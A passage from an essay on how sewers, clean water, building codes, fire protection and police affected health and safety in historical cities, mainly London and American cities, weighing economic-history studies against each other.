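Sewers are the favourite example in the argument from cities, so it matters how much they improved health. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, reports that in the middle of the 18th century, between 300 and 400 of every 1,000 babies born in London died before their first birthday, compared with about 180 in England as a whole and fewer than 100 in the most remote rural parishes. Small towns were dangerous too, and Davenport notes that market towns of only 2,000 or 3,000 people lost between 209 and 270 babies per 1,000 in the decades around 1700. People living close together infected each other, traders and migrants brought in new diseases, and few towns had a good way to dispose of human and animal waste.

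### Why London needed migrants

In 1967 the historian E. A. Wrigley published a simple model of what such death rates meant for London. The city grew from about 400,000 people in 1650 to 675,000 in 1750, an average of 2,750 a year. According to *Modelling regional imbalances in English plebeian migration to late eighteenth-century London*, Wrigley calculated that this growth required more than 8,000 migrants a year. The other 5,250 or so made up for the excess of deaths over births. London averaged about 540,000 residents over the century, so deaths must have exceeded births by about 10 per 1,000 residents each year.

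The rest of England had to supply those migrants. If births exceeded deaths by 5 per 1,000 in the countryside, providing 8,000 migrants a year would take the entire natural increase of a population of 1.6 million, at a time when England had little more than 5 million people. Wrigley estimated that about one English adult in six had lived in London at some time.

Another historian, Allan Sharlin, objected in 1978 that the excess of deaths may reflect who moved to cities more than how deadly the cities were. The encyclopedia entry *Cities, Demographic History of* summarises his argument that many migrants were unmarried servants and apprentices, who had few children in the city but sometimes died there. Suppose a city has 100,000 permanent residents, with 3,500 births and 3,400 deaths a year, and 20,000 temporary workers, with 100 births and 500 deaths. Its registers show 300 more deaths than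 births, although the permanent residents are increasing by 100 a year. A report in the Wellcome Library's collection quotes a much earlier writer, Morris, who pointed out that visitors to London could die there but "add nothing to the christenings".

Sharlin's objection weakens the evidence from the registers, but it can't explain why so many babies died, because the number of unmarried workers doesn't affect the share of babies who survive. So the urban mortality penalty was real, even if Wrigley's model overstates it. How city populations replaced themselves is still uncertain, and de Vries, in *Life, Death, and Migration in the Early Modern City*, calls the subject "dimly understood".

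### An improvement that came before the sewers

City life became much safer between about 1750 and 1820, before anyone had built a modern sewer system. Estimates of life expectancy in London in the early and middle 18th century range from 18 to 22 years. By about 1800, British cities could mostly maintain their populations without migrants. In the early 1840s, about 235 of every 1,000 babies died in Liverpool and Manchester, two of the unhealthiest cities in the country, a rate within the range for small market towns a century earlier.

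Davenport says the causes remain unclear, but partly credits the control of smallpox. People isolated the sick and inoculated the healthy, and after about 1800 they could use a much safer vaccine. Changes in how mothers fed their babies also seem to have helped in London. Vaccination is a defence, so this supports the general claim that people can make concentration safer, but not the more familiar claim that drains made cities healthier.

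Progress then stalled. *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (Szreter and Mooney, 1998) puts life expectancy in Britain's large provincial towns at only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. The official life tables for 1841, reproduced in another report in the Wellcome Library's collection, gave 26 years for Liverpool and 45 for the mostly rural county of Surrey. Szreter blames local politics, because local taxpayers preferred to keep taxes low even though fast-growing towns needed water, drains and decent housing.

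Davenport disputes this account. The estimate for the 1830s relies on Glasgow alone, and the one for the 1840s on Liverpool and Manchester. Deaths among children aged one to four did rise after about 1830, but the rise also occurred in villages, including an isolated parish in Devon, and it lasted until about 1870. Scarlet fever became more deadly and then less deadly over roughly the same period. In *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, a reply to further criticism from Szreter and Mooney, Davenport maintained that there was no robust evidence of a major fall in urban life expectancy.

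This dispute affects how much credit sewers deserve. If scarlet fever became milder after 1870, some of the improvement that followed would have happened even if towns had built nothing. British cities became as healthy as the countryside in the 1930s, and then healthier. In the United States, according to NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, the gap in death rates between cities and the countryside had almost disappeared by the 1940s.

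### Clean water in American cities

In the best-known estimate of what closed the gap, published in 2005, the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller credited clean water with nearly half the fall in deaths in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. They compared 13 cities that started filtering their water through sand, or disinfecting it with chlorine, in different years. If deaths fell in one city soon after it began filtering, with no similar fall in cities that still used unfiltered water, filtering was probably the cause. Their calculation allowed for permanent differences between cities, changes that affected every city in the same year, and each city's own long-term trend.

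They measured the effect on the logarithm of the death rate. Filtration and chlorination together changed it by −0.13, which means that they cut the death rate by about 12%:

e^(−0.13) − 1 ≈ −0.12

The overall death rate fell by 30% during the period, so clean water accounts for 0.12/0.30, or about 41%, of the fall. For infants, the log effect of −0.46 is a cut of about 37%, out of a total fall of 62%, so clean water's share is 59%. *Erratum*, by Cutler and Miller, corrects the original article, which treated the logarithms as percentages and gave shares of 43% for all deaths and 74% for infants.

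Most of the lives saved in this estimate were not saved from waterborne diseases. Typhoid, diarrhoea and similar illnesses account for only about 5% of the total fall in deaths, compared with 8% for pneumonia, 5% for tuberculosis and 4% for meningitis. Dirty water may have weakened people so that other infections killed them, but Cutler and Miller could trace only 29 of the 41 percentage points to particular causes of death.

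Anderson, Charles and Rees used a similar method on 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 in *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2019), a draft of an article published in 2022. They also tested sewage treatment, distant reservoirs and clean-milk rules. Filtering the water cut typhoid deaths by about 36% and infant deaths by 11–12%, but the estimated 1–2% fall in total deaths was too small to distinguish from no effect. They found little evidence that any of the other measures saved lives.

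Their figures also leave most of the improvement unexplained. Infant deaths fell from 383 per 100,000 residents in 1900 to 80 in 1940. By their estimate, the 1940 figure would have been 97 without any filtration plants. Filters therefore account for 17 of the 303 fewer deaths per 100,000, or about 6%.

Anderson and colleagues then checked the earlier data to see why the results differed so much. They found that Cutler and Miller had copied 79 of 410 infant death counts incorrectly. For Pittsburgh in 1904, for example, Cutler and Miller appear to have entered 771 deaths instead of 1,771. The table shows how the estimated benefit of filtration shrank as Anderson and colleagues made each change. The estimates are in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

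| Change to the analysis | Reduction in all deaths | Reduction in infant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 16 | 43 |
| Remove years affected by missing data for Memphis | 13 | 37 |
| Use consistent population figures (all deaths) or correct the copied counts (infants) | 8 | 13 |
| Correct the dates when cities began treating water | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Use Anderson and colleagues' own method on the same cities | 4.2 | 9.6 |

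A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of residents, and nobody counted residents between censuses. Cutler and Miller used published death rates up to 1917 and calculated their own after that. If officials underestimate a city's population by 10%, its calculated death rate is 11% too high, and a later switch to better figures looks like an improvement in health.

In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, Cutler and Miller (2022) accepted the clear mistakes and agreed that the effect on infants was smaller than they had thought. But they still attributed 38% of the fall in total deaths to filtration and defended their population figures. Anderson and colleagues continued the argument over those figures in a rejoinder.

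Anderson and colleagues have the better case on infant deaths. The effect on total deaths is less certain, but dirty water is most dangerous to small children, so it would be strange if the estimated benefit to infants shrank sharply while the benefit to the whole population barely changed. A large effect on total deaths would mean that filters saved many adults, mostly from diseases that don't spread through water.

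An intervention can have a small effect on average but a large one for some people. In later work described by NBER, chlorination had no observable effect on deaths among white infants but cut deaths among Black infants by 9%. Black families may have been less able to boil or disinfect their own water. In the same research, filters reduced deaths from diarrhoea among small children by 15% outside the summer but had little effect from June to September, when these deaths surged. Spoiled food or contact with other people probably caused many of the summer deaths, and better refrigeration may have prevented more of them than waterworks did.

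None of this tests the effect of sewers, because Anderson and colleagues compared cities that already had them and then added another protection. Every major American city had sewers by the early 1900s except Baltimore, which finished its system in 1915, and death rates had been falling for decades.

### Water and sewers together

*Watersheds in Child Mortality* (2019), by Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin, covers the earlier period, following 60 Massachusetts towns from 1880 to 1920. The state required the towns around Boston to join a shared sewer system because their waste flowed down the rivers into Boston's harbour. Many of these towns also received clean water from protected reservoirs.

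Towns that choose to build sewers may differ from those that don't, for instance by being richer or having more energetic doctors. Around Boston, however, the date when a town got its sewers depended mainly on its elevation, its distance from the harbour, and whether the workers ran into quicksand or boulders. It had little to do with the health of the town's children. This makes it more likely that any sudden improvement in their health came from the pipes. Alsan and Goldin left out Boston itself, which had started the projects.

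Clean water or sewers alone did little for children's health. Together they accounted for about a third of the fall in deaths among children under five and 48% of the fall among infants. One probable reason is that germs from human waste can reach a child in several ways. A family with clean tap water but no sewer can still pick up germs from flies or a dirty yard, and one with a sewer but no clean water can still drink them. Sewers also work better with piped water to flush them.

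Testing protections one at a time can understate what they do together. The calculation about layers of fire protection assumed that each layer stops a fixed share of the danger, whatever the others do. But in Massachusetts, the value of a sewer depended on whether the town also had clean water, so a council that tried only one of them could easily have decided that neither was worth the money.

Water and sewers made a large difference, but deaths among under-fives also fell substantially in towns that received neither. Between 1880 and 1920, they fell by about 41% in those towns, compared with about 55% in the 15 towns that got both.

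Evidence from Europe supports the same conclusion. Helgertz (2019) found extra gains in Swedish towns that had both water and sewer systems, though the overall effects were smaller than those reported for big cities. Anderson and colleagues cite research finding that connecting a Paris neighbourhood to the sewers between 1880 and 1914 added several years to its residents' life expectancy.

*The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861-1900* (Chapman, 2018) measures total investment in public works by each town's outstanding loans per resident, since English and Welsh towns borrowed almost all the money they invested. About half of this debt was for water and sewers, and much of the rest paid for streets, parks and other improvements. A direct comparison suggests that this investment explains about 30% of the fall in urban deaths.

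The direct comparison may give too low a figure, because unhealthy towns had more reason to spend, so high spending could go with high death rates even where the sewers worked. To reduce this problem, Chapman used spending in the previous decade to predict current spending, and estimated the effect from the predicted part. The result rose to between 54% and 60%. But a sewer still carries waste ten years after it is built, so past spending may affect health directly, which would violate the method's assumption. Chapman acknowledges this and ran several checks. For example, towns that spent more did not have fewer deaths from violence or childbirth, which they might have had if the method were merely picking out well-run towns.

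Hull and Sunderland, two ports in north-east England, had similar life expectancies in the 1860s. In the 1890s Hull spent about £6.60 per resident a year on sanitary works and Sunderland £3.20, and people in Hull could expect to live three years longer than people in Sunderland. Davenport's figures show that the risk of death for children aged one to four also fell more in Hull between those decades, by about 30% compared with 20% in Sunderland. Babies did not benefit in either town. Of the 15 large English towns in Davenport's data, seven had higher infant mortality in the 1890s than in the 1860s, after three decades of heavy spending. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains for infants in Massachusetts.

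Findings also differ on diseases that spread through the air. Chapman attributes up to 30% of the decline in these diseases to investment, perhaps because it reduced overcrowding or left people stronger. Alsan and Goldin found no effect on tuberculosis, and Helgertz found none on airborne disease in Sweden. If they are right, the higher estimates for Britain probably include some improvements that had other causes.

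### How long London waited

Cholera reached London in February 1832 and killed more than 5,000 people there that year. It killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848–49 and nearly 11,000 in 1853–54. In 1865 the main parts of a new sewer system began carrying the city's waste to outfalls far downstream. The defence lag was 33 years, or 43 if measured to the system's completion in 1875. The last epidemic, in 1866, killed more than 5,000 people. Most of them lived in the East End, where the new sewers were not yet in use and a water company had let polluted river water into its supply.

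One cause of the delay was a wrong theory of disease. Most doctors and officials believed that miasma, the foul air from rotting matter, made people ill. The reformer Edwin Chadwick therefore wanted above all to get filth away from houses. In the late 1840s London's sewer commissioners tried to prevent disease by having householders drain their cesspits into the sewers, which emptied into the Thames. Several companies took drinking water from the same stretch of river, so the reform probably spread cholera.

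The physician John Snow argued in 1849 that cholera spread through water, and he was able to test this during the epidemic of 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets in south London, and one of them, Lambeth, had moved its intake upstream to cleaner water in 1852. In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, Snow counted 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Lambeth and 315 per 10,000 supplied by its rival, Southwark and Vauxhall. Neighbours breathed the same air, so foul air could not explain the difference. A government committee nevertheless rejected his conclusions in 1855.

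By then Parliament had acted on the water supply anyway, with an 1852 law that ordered the companies to stop taking water from the tidal Thames by 1855. Moving a pipe was much cheaper than rebuilding a city's drains, and it happened a decade sooner.

Cost and divided authority held up the sewers. For much of this period no single body could plan drains for the whole of London, and parishes argued over who should pay. Parliament created the Metropolitan Board of Works in 1855, but the government could veto the board's plans, and they spent years disputing where the sewage should go. In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames smelled so bad that members of Parliament, who met beside it, could hardly bear to work. Within weeks they passed a law that let the board borrow £3 million and build the system designed by its chief engineer, Joseph Bazalgette.

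Boston's system began in much the same way. Alsan and Goldin trace it to wealthy residents' complaints about the stench in the 1870s. People in both cities were partly wrong about why they needed these systems, but the systems still helped because the smell and the germs came from the same source. People might take much longer to address a hazard that gives the powerful no such warning.

The third obstacle was who could vote. Local taxes, known as rates, fell on people who occupied property, and these ratepayers elected the councils and parish bodies that decided what to build. The poorest tenants, who usually had the worst drains, mostly had no vote. Szreter calls the result ratepayer "economy". In the late 1860s Parliament gave the vote to many more working men in towns, and investment grew quickly over the following decades. By 1900 towns' debt for public works was more than eight times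 its 1851 level. The wider vote may have helped, but towns were also getting richer, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much.

The lag was longer than it looks when counted from 1832. Cholera was terrifying, but even in the middle of the nineteenth century, more ordinary causes killed about 50,000 Londoners a year. The danger had also been known long before 1832. *John Graunt, The Law of Natural Decline and the Origins of Urban Historical Demography* (Smith, 2012) discusses the London merchant who in 1662 used the city's records to show that it buried more people than it baptised. Counting from Graunt's book, Londoners waited about 200 years for the sewers.

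The sewers did not make London healthy at once, either. The city's last cholera epidemic was in 1866, but the life tables in Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse* show men's life expectancy rising only from 35.7 years in the 1860s to 38.0 in the 1870s and 41.2 in the 1890s. It then jumped to 47.2 in the first decade of the 20th century, a generation after Bazalgette's system was complete.

### Defences or wealth

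The older explanation for this improvement is that people became richer and ate better. The physician Thomas McKeown argued this for Britain, pointing out that airborne diseases accounted for more of the decline in deaths than waterborne ones did, and that sewers don't stop airborne diseases. The results from Massachusetts and Sweden give this argument some support.

But wealth wasn't enough by itself. Between about 1650 and 1750, life expectancy in England fell to its lowest level in five centuries, although wages were comparatively high. It also stagnated from about 1820 to 1870, while Britain became the richest industrial country in the world. In both periods more people were moving into towns, and higher incomes did not protect them from each other's infections.

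The defences also depended partly on wealth, so the two explanations overlap. Towns could borrow for sewers because they had valuable property to tax, and a poorer country would have found Bazalgette's system much harder to afford. Chapman tried to separate the two by comparing towns of similar wealth, and still found fewer deaths in those that invested more. Many rich towns put off building sewers, but a poor town might have been unable to build them at all.

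The claim that defences made concentration safe is therefore too strong if "defences" means only water and sewers. In the most favourable credible estimates, they account for between a third and 60% of the fall in deaths during the decades when towns built them. Rising wealth doesn't explain all of the rest, which is also due to smallpox vaccination, changes in scarlet fever that nobody brought about, and probably safer food. Even so, a town council in 1850 that relied on prosperity alone would have waited about twenty years before its residents lived any longer.

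## Whether building codes, fire brigades and police made cities safe

Disease killed far more city people than fire or crime did, but the argument from cities relies on all three hazards. Besides sewers, its standard examples of defensive institutions are building codes and police. Their effects should be easier to see than those of sewers, because Parliament wrote London's building code within five months of a single disaster and the city's professional police began work on a known date.

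### What Parliament required after the Great Fire

In September 1666 a fire destroyed 13,200 houses and 87 churches in London, along with courts and jails, according to UK Parliament's *An Act for rebuilding the City of London*. Parliament passed the *Rebuilding of London Act 1666* the following February (the legal year then ended in March). The Act required every outside wall to be brick or stone, though builders could use oak for door and window frames and the beams over shopfronts. It allowed only four kinds of house: two storeys above the cellar on by-lanes, three on larger streets, four on principal streets, and mansions of up to four storeys set back from the street. Even in the smallest houses, the wall shared with the neighbours had to be at least one and a half bricks thick up to the garret, which made it harder for a fire to pass from house to house.

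The Act made whoever built first put up the whole shared wall. The neighbour could not build against it until he had repaid half the cost with 6% annual interest, so nobody could save money by waiting for the house next door to go up. If the wall cost £40 and the neighbour built two years later, he owed £22.40.

The City appointed surveyors sworn to enforce the rules. A builder who broke the rules had to give a bond to correct the house or pull it down. If he refused, he could go to jail until he complied, or the aldermen could have the house demolished. The aldermen could also keep trades that risked starting fires off the main streets. If brickmakers or workmen combined to raise their charges, judges could fix prices and wages, and a bricklayer who refused to work at the official rate risked a month in jail. Craftsmen from outside the City gained the right to work there for at least seven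 years, which increased the supply of labour.

Parliament also ordered a yearly fast, because it blamed the fire on the citizens' "manifold Iniquities". It was partly wrong about the cause but still chose a useful remedy, as happened with the sewers two centuries later.

### What ended the great fires

Frost and Jones, two economic historians, use the term "fire gap" for the fall in the number of fires in richer countries' cities during the nineteenth century while the population of those cities grew. They explain the fall by less flammable building materials and larger house plots, which meant flames had further to jump. They attribute both changes mainly to rising incomes and think urban planning contributed little.

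The larger plots complicate the argument from cities. Houses stood further apart, so some of the safety came from reducing concentration, at least at the scale of the street.

Jones (2020) dates the main improvement to after 1750, when fires became much rarer and, on average, less destructive. Jones attributes this mostly to brick and tile, especially tile roofs in place of thatch, and partly to the Improvement Acts, which let towns regulate their streets and buildings. Hand-worked pumps could hardly cope with a big fire.

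If Jones has the date right, electric light cannot have started the decline, because it came more than a century later. Open flames were also still common when the decline began. Barr (2018) quotes a description of American cities in 1800 as "awash in ignition sources", from candles to cooking stoves, and people in Britain lit and heated their homes similarly. Fires must have started to decline because sparks were landing on things that were less likely to burn.

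A gradual change in materials could still produce a steep fall in great fires. Suppose each burning house ignites 1.2 others on average, so that a fire keeps growing. If owners replace a quarter of the houses with ones that don't burn, the average falls to 0.9 and most fires die out by themselves.

Fire brigades also did little to cause the early decline in great fires. London's insurers ran brigades from the late seventeenth century to protect the houses they covered, but their crews pumped by hand, and Parliament didn't give the city a public brigade until the 1860s. Great fires were already becoming less common in Britain by the time steam engines and hydrants made brigades much more effective.

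The effect of building codes is harder to separate from the effect of brick, because the codes required brick. London offers some evidence that the rules themselves mattered. The City never again burned on the scale of 1666 in peacetime, whereas Southwark, which was across the river and not covered by the Act, lost several hundred houses to a fire in 1676. But the Act applied only to new buildings, and the City was unusual because the fire had just destroyed most of its old ones. In a town where owners replace 1% of the houses each year, about 60% of the old wooden houses would still be standing fifty years after a perfect code came into force.

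Cities tended to burn several times before they changed their rules. The Roots of Progress's list of great fires has London burning in 1135 and 1212, so the lag between danger and defence there was more than five centuries. Heritage of London Trust's *Legal changes* describes London as late by European standards. Boston burned in 1711, 1760 and 1787, yet it still had few if any rules on the quality of buildings when it burned again in 1872, according to the American Economic Association. A Boston landowner who put up a fine new building could expect little extra rent while the rest of the street was run-down. Fire safety has the same problem, because the owner of a brick house pays for protection that the whole street shares. This may be one reason for the delay. A building code solves the problem by making everyone build safely.

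A code can also make safe materials cheaper and better. Coluccia and Squiccarini compared Boston with Chicago, which banned wooden buildings within its borders after its great fire in 1871. Innovation in construction then rose sharply in Chicago, mostly in materials other than wood. Boston passed no construction rules after its fire and had no such rise. So regulation may have led to some of the better materials that ended the great fires.

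However, Coluccia and Squiccarini measured innovation, not safety. Boston has no later entry in the list of great fires, even though it didn't copy Chicago's ban. Brick, tile and wider spacing probably did the most to end great fires, and rising incomes paid for much of that. Codes helped most where they made a whole district change at once, as in London.

### London's first professional police

The Metropolitan Police, or the Met, began patrolling London on 29 September 1829. Until then each parish had paid for its own watchmen, so rich parishes had better ones. A few hundred constables and patrolmen worked for the magistrates' offices, and many earned part of their living from rewards for catching criminals. Nobody paid them a reward for a crime that didn't happen. Robert Peel, the minister who created the Met, made preventing crime its main task. By May 1830 it had more than 3,000 officers,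 who wore conspicuous uniforms and walked short, regular beats at 2.5 miles an hour. (Discipline took longer. Dismissals for being drunk on duty rose every Christmas.)

*The Impact of the First Professional Police Forces on Crime* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2021) maps the burglaries, robberies and killings tried at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1821 and 1837. It compares the area within four miles of Charing Cross, where officers were probably most visible, with two areas the Metropolitan Police did not cover: the outskirts more than seven miles away and the City of London, the old square mile at the centre.

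Bindler and Hjalmarsson's second source was the daily reports of eight magistrates' offices, which include minor offences and crimes with no known suspect. These reports cover all of London, so the researchers had no comparison area and could only compare January to April 1828 with the same months after the reform.

| Crime | Source | Change after 1829 |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | Old Bailey trials | 40–46% fewer |
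| Burglary | Old Bailey trials | No clear change |
| Homicide | Old Bailey trials | No clear change |
| All violent crime | Daily reports | 39% less |
| All property crime | Daily reports | 8% more |

The result for robbery, a fall of between 12 and 15 trials a year, is less secure than it looks. When Bindler and Hjalmarsson used a model that measures change in proportion to each area's usual number of robberies, the fall was about 30% and the statistical evidence was weaker. Some robbers may have moved out of the Met's reach, since robbery trials from the outskirts doubled over the full period, but there were too few of these trials to account for the fall in the centre.

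The police probably didn't cause more theft, even though recorded property crime rose. Reports of thefts and similar crimes with no known suspect fell by about a quarter, while charges against suspects rose by 21%. Officers may have caught more thieves in the act, and victims may have reported more thefts once there were officers to tell. Either would raise recorded crime even if actual crime fell, so violence may also have fallen by more than the records show.

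Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2021) calculate in *Do police reduce crime?*, a summary for policymakers, that preventing one violent crime a year took about ten Metropolitan Police officers, who together earned about £500. This overstates the net cost of the force because it doesn't subtract what parishes had been paying their watchmen or the value of preventing any thefts.

Police forces outside London did not always achieve the same results. Parliament allowed English and Welsh counties to create their own forces in 1839 and required them to do so in 1856. Bindler and Hjalmarsson followed 48 counties from 1832 to 1865 and compared those that already had a force with those that did not. On average, a new force made no difference to the number of people charged with crimes. But in the ten counties that started with at least one officer for every 1,500 people, total charges fell by about 19%, charges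 for violent crimes by 18% and charges for property crimes by 14%. The effect took about three years to appear and then increased.

A small police force gave no measurable protection, so having a force was not enough. A government could make the same mistake by setting up an AI inspectorate with a handful of staff.

### Homicide fell before the police arrived

The Metropolitan Police had no visible effect on homicide, but this is weak evidence that they didn't reduce it, because the Old Bailey held only 258 homicide trials in 17 years and coroners missed many murders, especially poisonings. The better reason to doubt that police made cities safe from murder is that homicide had already been getting rarer for centuries.

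The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated homicide rates in several parts of Europe since the Middle Ages, using coroners' rolls, court records and, for later periods, national statistics. In England the rate fell over several centuries, mostly before 1829. The early figures are rough, partly because the populations of medieval towns are uncertain, but the decline is too large for such errors to explain all of it. London had well over a million people by 1829, so the decline continued as more people crowded together.

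Better medicine can't explain much of the early decline, because surgeons could do little for a deep stab wound until the late nineteenth century. The sociologist Norbert Elias thought that people learned self-control as kings took over the use of force and nobles had to win favour at court instead of fighting. Law courts may also have helped by giving people another way to settle quarrels, and trade by giving them reasons to stay on good terms. The decline came later in Italy than in England, which may fit these theories, since Italy had no single government until the nineteenth century. But literacy, religion and customs about carrying weapons changed over the same centuries, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

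Defensive institutions may still have helped. Courts are defensive institutions too, and a court that hears a land dispute may prevent a killing without involving the police. England's courts also relied on the fear of severe punishment, and robbers and burglars could be hanged until 1837. The authorities called in soldiers to stop riots. Peel's principles presented the police as an alternative to both military force and severe punishment.

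### Skulls from the first towns and states

Written records of homicide don't go back far enough to show what happened when people first moved into towns, but skeletons do. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, collected data on 3,539 skeletons from seven countries between Turkey and Iran. They counted weapon wounds and skull injuries above the line where a hat brim would sit, since falls usually damage the head lower down. Of the 3,539 people, 323, or 9.1%, had such injuries.

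Injuries were most common in the Chalcolithic period, when the first cities and early forms of the state appeared. The table converts the estimates from logarithms into percentages of the Chalcolithic level. The estimates account for differences between regions and for unusual sites such as battlefields and royal tombs.

| Period | Approximate dates (BCE) | Share of people with injuries, compared with the Chalcolithic |
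|---|---|---|
| Neolithic | 12,000–4,500 | 26% |
| Chalcolithic | 4,500–3,300 | 100% |
| Early Bronze Age | 3,300–2,000 | 45% |
| Middle Bronze Age | 2,000–1,550 | 16% |
| Iron Age | 1,200–400 | 33% |

The Middle Bronze Age figure means injuries were about 84% less common than in the Chalcolithic. The article gives this as a fall of about 6%, which seems to be an error in converting the logarithm. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true fall could be anywhere from about a third to 96%. The table omits the Late Bronze Age because only 65 skeletons date from it.

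Baten and colleagues suggest that violence rose when people crowded into towns whose rulers could not yet settle disputes, then fell as states developed law codes, courts and long-distance trade. Violence rose again after about 1500 BCE, during a long drought, the collapse of several states and the rise of empires that fought with mass armies. They stress that matching dates can't prove that states caused the decline. Many killings also can't be detected from skeletons, since a knife in the stomach may leave no mark on bone.

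The data do count against blaming crowding itself, since urban sites had no more injuries than rural ones after adjusting for the period. If the pattern is real, cities were dangerous for at least a thousand years before institutions reduced the danger, much as London's water was unsafe for a long time before institutions improved it.

People outside these states may also have suffered for the peace within them. In Mesopotamia, 6.3% of skeletons had injuries, compared with 18.6% in Iran, and Mesopotamian kings recorded many campaigns along their eastern borders. Baten and colleagues think these states redirected some of their violence towards outsiders. This fits the view that early states took from people as well as protecting them.

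### What more police do in modern cities

The long decline shows that homicide can fall without professional police, but it doesn't tell a mayor whether to hire more of them today. That is difficult to measure because cities with more crime tend to hire more officers, just as unhealthy towns had more reason to spend on sewers. Chalfin and McCrary (2018), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, concentrated on a more mundane problem, which is that American data on police numbers contain many errors. McCrary (2018) calls the errors in year-to-year changes "shockingly high". If they are random, they make police look less effective than they are:

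estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + E)

Here V is the real variation in police numbers and E is the variation from counting errors. If E is three times as large as V, the estimate will be a quarter of the true effect. Chalfin and McCrary corrected for this by using two separate counts of officers, one from the FBI and one from the Census Bureau. Two agencies are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same year, so a change that appears in both counts is probably real.

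In an earlier version of the paper, covering cities from 1960 to 2010, Chalfin and McCrary estimated that a 10% increase in police reduces the total cost of crime by about 5%, weighting each crime by the harm it does. Police reduced violent crime more than property crime, as the Met seems to have done. McCrary adds that studies like this measure short-run effects, and that estimating long-run ones requires much stronger assumptions. It would therefore be a mistake to use these figures to estimate how much of modern cities' safety is due to two centuries of policing.

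*Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) studied the benefits and costs of larger police forces in 242 American cities between 1981 and 2018. It used two methods, one based on two counts of officers and the other on federal grants that paid cities to hire more, and they gave similar results. Each additional officer prevented 0.06 to 0.1 homicides a year, so saving one life a year took 10 to 17 officers and cost $1.6 million to $2.7 million. American economists commonly value a life saved at more than $7 million. Relative to population, the reduction in homicides was about twice as large for Black people as for white people.

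Most of this benefit seems to have come from deterrence, as Peel intended. Each officer prevented roughly 18 to 24 serious crimes a year, while arrests for serious crimes fell by 1 to 1.6 per officer. If police had worked mainly by locking up more offenders, those arrests should have risen.

### The price of policing

Larger forces also made many more arrests for minor offences such as drinking in public, disorderly conduct and possessing drugs. Chalfin and colleagues estimate that each additional officer made between 7 and 22 of these arrests a year. Given the number of officers needed to prevent one homicide, that is roughly 120 to 220 minor arrests for each life saved. People who are arrested can lose their jobs or spend a few nights in jail, and some research suggests that time in jail makes people more likely to commit crimes later.

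Relative to population, the increase in arrests for drug possession and alcohol offences was 2.5 to 3 times as large for Black Americans as for white Americans. The gap was smaller for minor offences as a whole, and the evidence for it was weaker. Chalfin and colleagues also estimate that hiring enough officers to prevent one homicide leads to 7 to 10 incidents in which police use force, about half of them against Black people. This estimate assumes that police use force in 2.5% of arrests, a figure taken from an earlier study because the United States doesn't collect national data on police use of force.

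Additional police therefore both helped and harmed Black residents more, though the people helped were often not the ones harmed. In a 2020 version of the paper, Chalfin and colleagues also reported that cities with large Black populations benefited less from hiring more police.

Cities could avoid some of these harms. They could stop arresting people for possessing small amounts of drugs, which would remove one of the largest racial gaps without dismissing any officers. Chalfin and colleagues also list measures that have reduced crime in some places without relying on arrests, including street lighting, restoring vacant lots, summer jobs for teenagers and cognitive behavioural therapy. But programmes that depend on social services are often hard to expand, and no large American city has yet replaced much of its police force with them.

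Police can reasonably take credit for much of the fall in street robbery in central London after 1829, and adequately staffed forces still prevent violence today. But most of the long decline in homicide happened before professional police existed, so they account for very little of it. Homicide also rose in much of the Western world from the 1960s to the early 1990s, after professional police had become universal, before falling again. Police are therefore only one of the things that determine how violent a city is.

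## What happened when people tried to limit or leave cities

Whether it would have been a mistake to avoid cities depends on what would have happened without them, which evidence about sewers, brick and police can't settle. Several governments have tried to limit the growth of their cities, and people have left some very large settlements. These cases offer some evidence, but none is a clean experiment, because the policy often failed or something else changed at the same time.

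### London's building bans

In July 1580 Elizabeth I banned new houses within three miles of the gates of London. *A New History of London Including Westminster and Southwark* (Noorthouck, 1773) reprints the whole proclamation. Elizabeth thought London had too many people for its officers to govern, and that food might become scarce or expensive. She also feared that plague would spread quickly through poor families "heaped up together, and in a sort smothered" in small rooms, and that visitors to the law courts would carry it to the rest of the country. She acknowledged that Londoners were healthier at the time than anyone could remember, so she was acting on a forecast. According to the online chronology Sanitarc, officials also blamed overcrowding for fires and the price of fuel across the whole series of Elizabethan proclamations.

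Under the 1580 ban, nobody could build a house where none had stood in living memory, and only one family could live in each existing house. Officials had to seize the building materials for public use and jail builders, and any workmen who ignored a warning, until they gave a bond not to reoffend. Lodgers who had moved in during the previous seven years had until 1 November to find homes elsewhere in the country, where Elizabeth said many houses stood empty. She left the mayor and local justices to agree on how to enforce the ban.

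Parliament passed a similar ban in 1593, and James I and Charles I issued further proclamations. Officials fined some builders and pulled down some houses. But migrants kept arriving and paying rent, and the Crown found it could make money from the builders. In 1631 the Earl of Bedford paid £2,000 for permission to build Covent Garden. In 1657, under Oliver Cromwell, Parliament fined the owners of many newer houses a year's rent, which in effect let them keep the houses.

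London's population roughly tripled under the bans, from perhaps 100,000–150,000 in 1580 to about 400,000 in 1650. If everyone had obeyed the ban on building and the migrants had still come, a house that held six people in 1580 would have held about 19 by 1650. The bans may well have made crowding worse, because an extra family in an old house was easier to hide than a new house. Builders who expected officials to demolish their work also had little reason to build well.

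Elizabeth's forecast was correct. Plague killed about a fifth of Londoners in both 1603 and 1625. The failure of the bans shows how hard it was for a government with few officials to stop people from moving where they wanted to live. It isn't evidence that a smaller London would have been worse, because there was no smaller London to compare. Because death rates were higher in cities, many migrants would probably have lived longer if they had stayed at home, though they would have given up London's wages.

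The orders that tried to limit London also tried to make it safer, and later governments kept only the rule about safer building. Early in the reign of Charles I, a new proclamation required builders in and around London to make outside walls of brick, or brick and stone. Parliament imposed a similar rule about forty years later, after the Great Fire.

### Spreading out American cities

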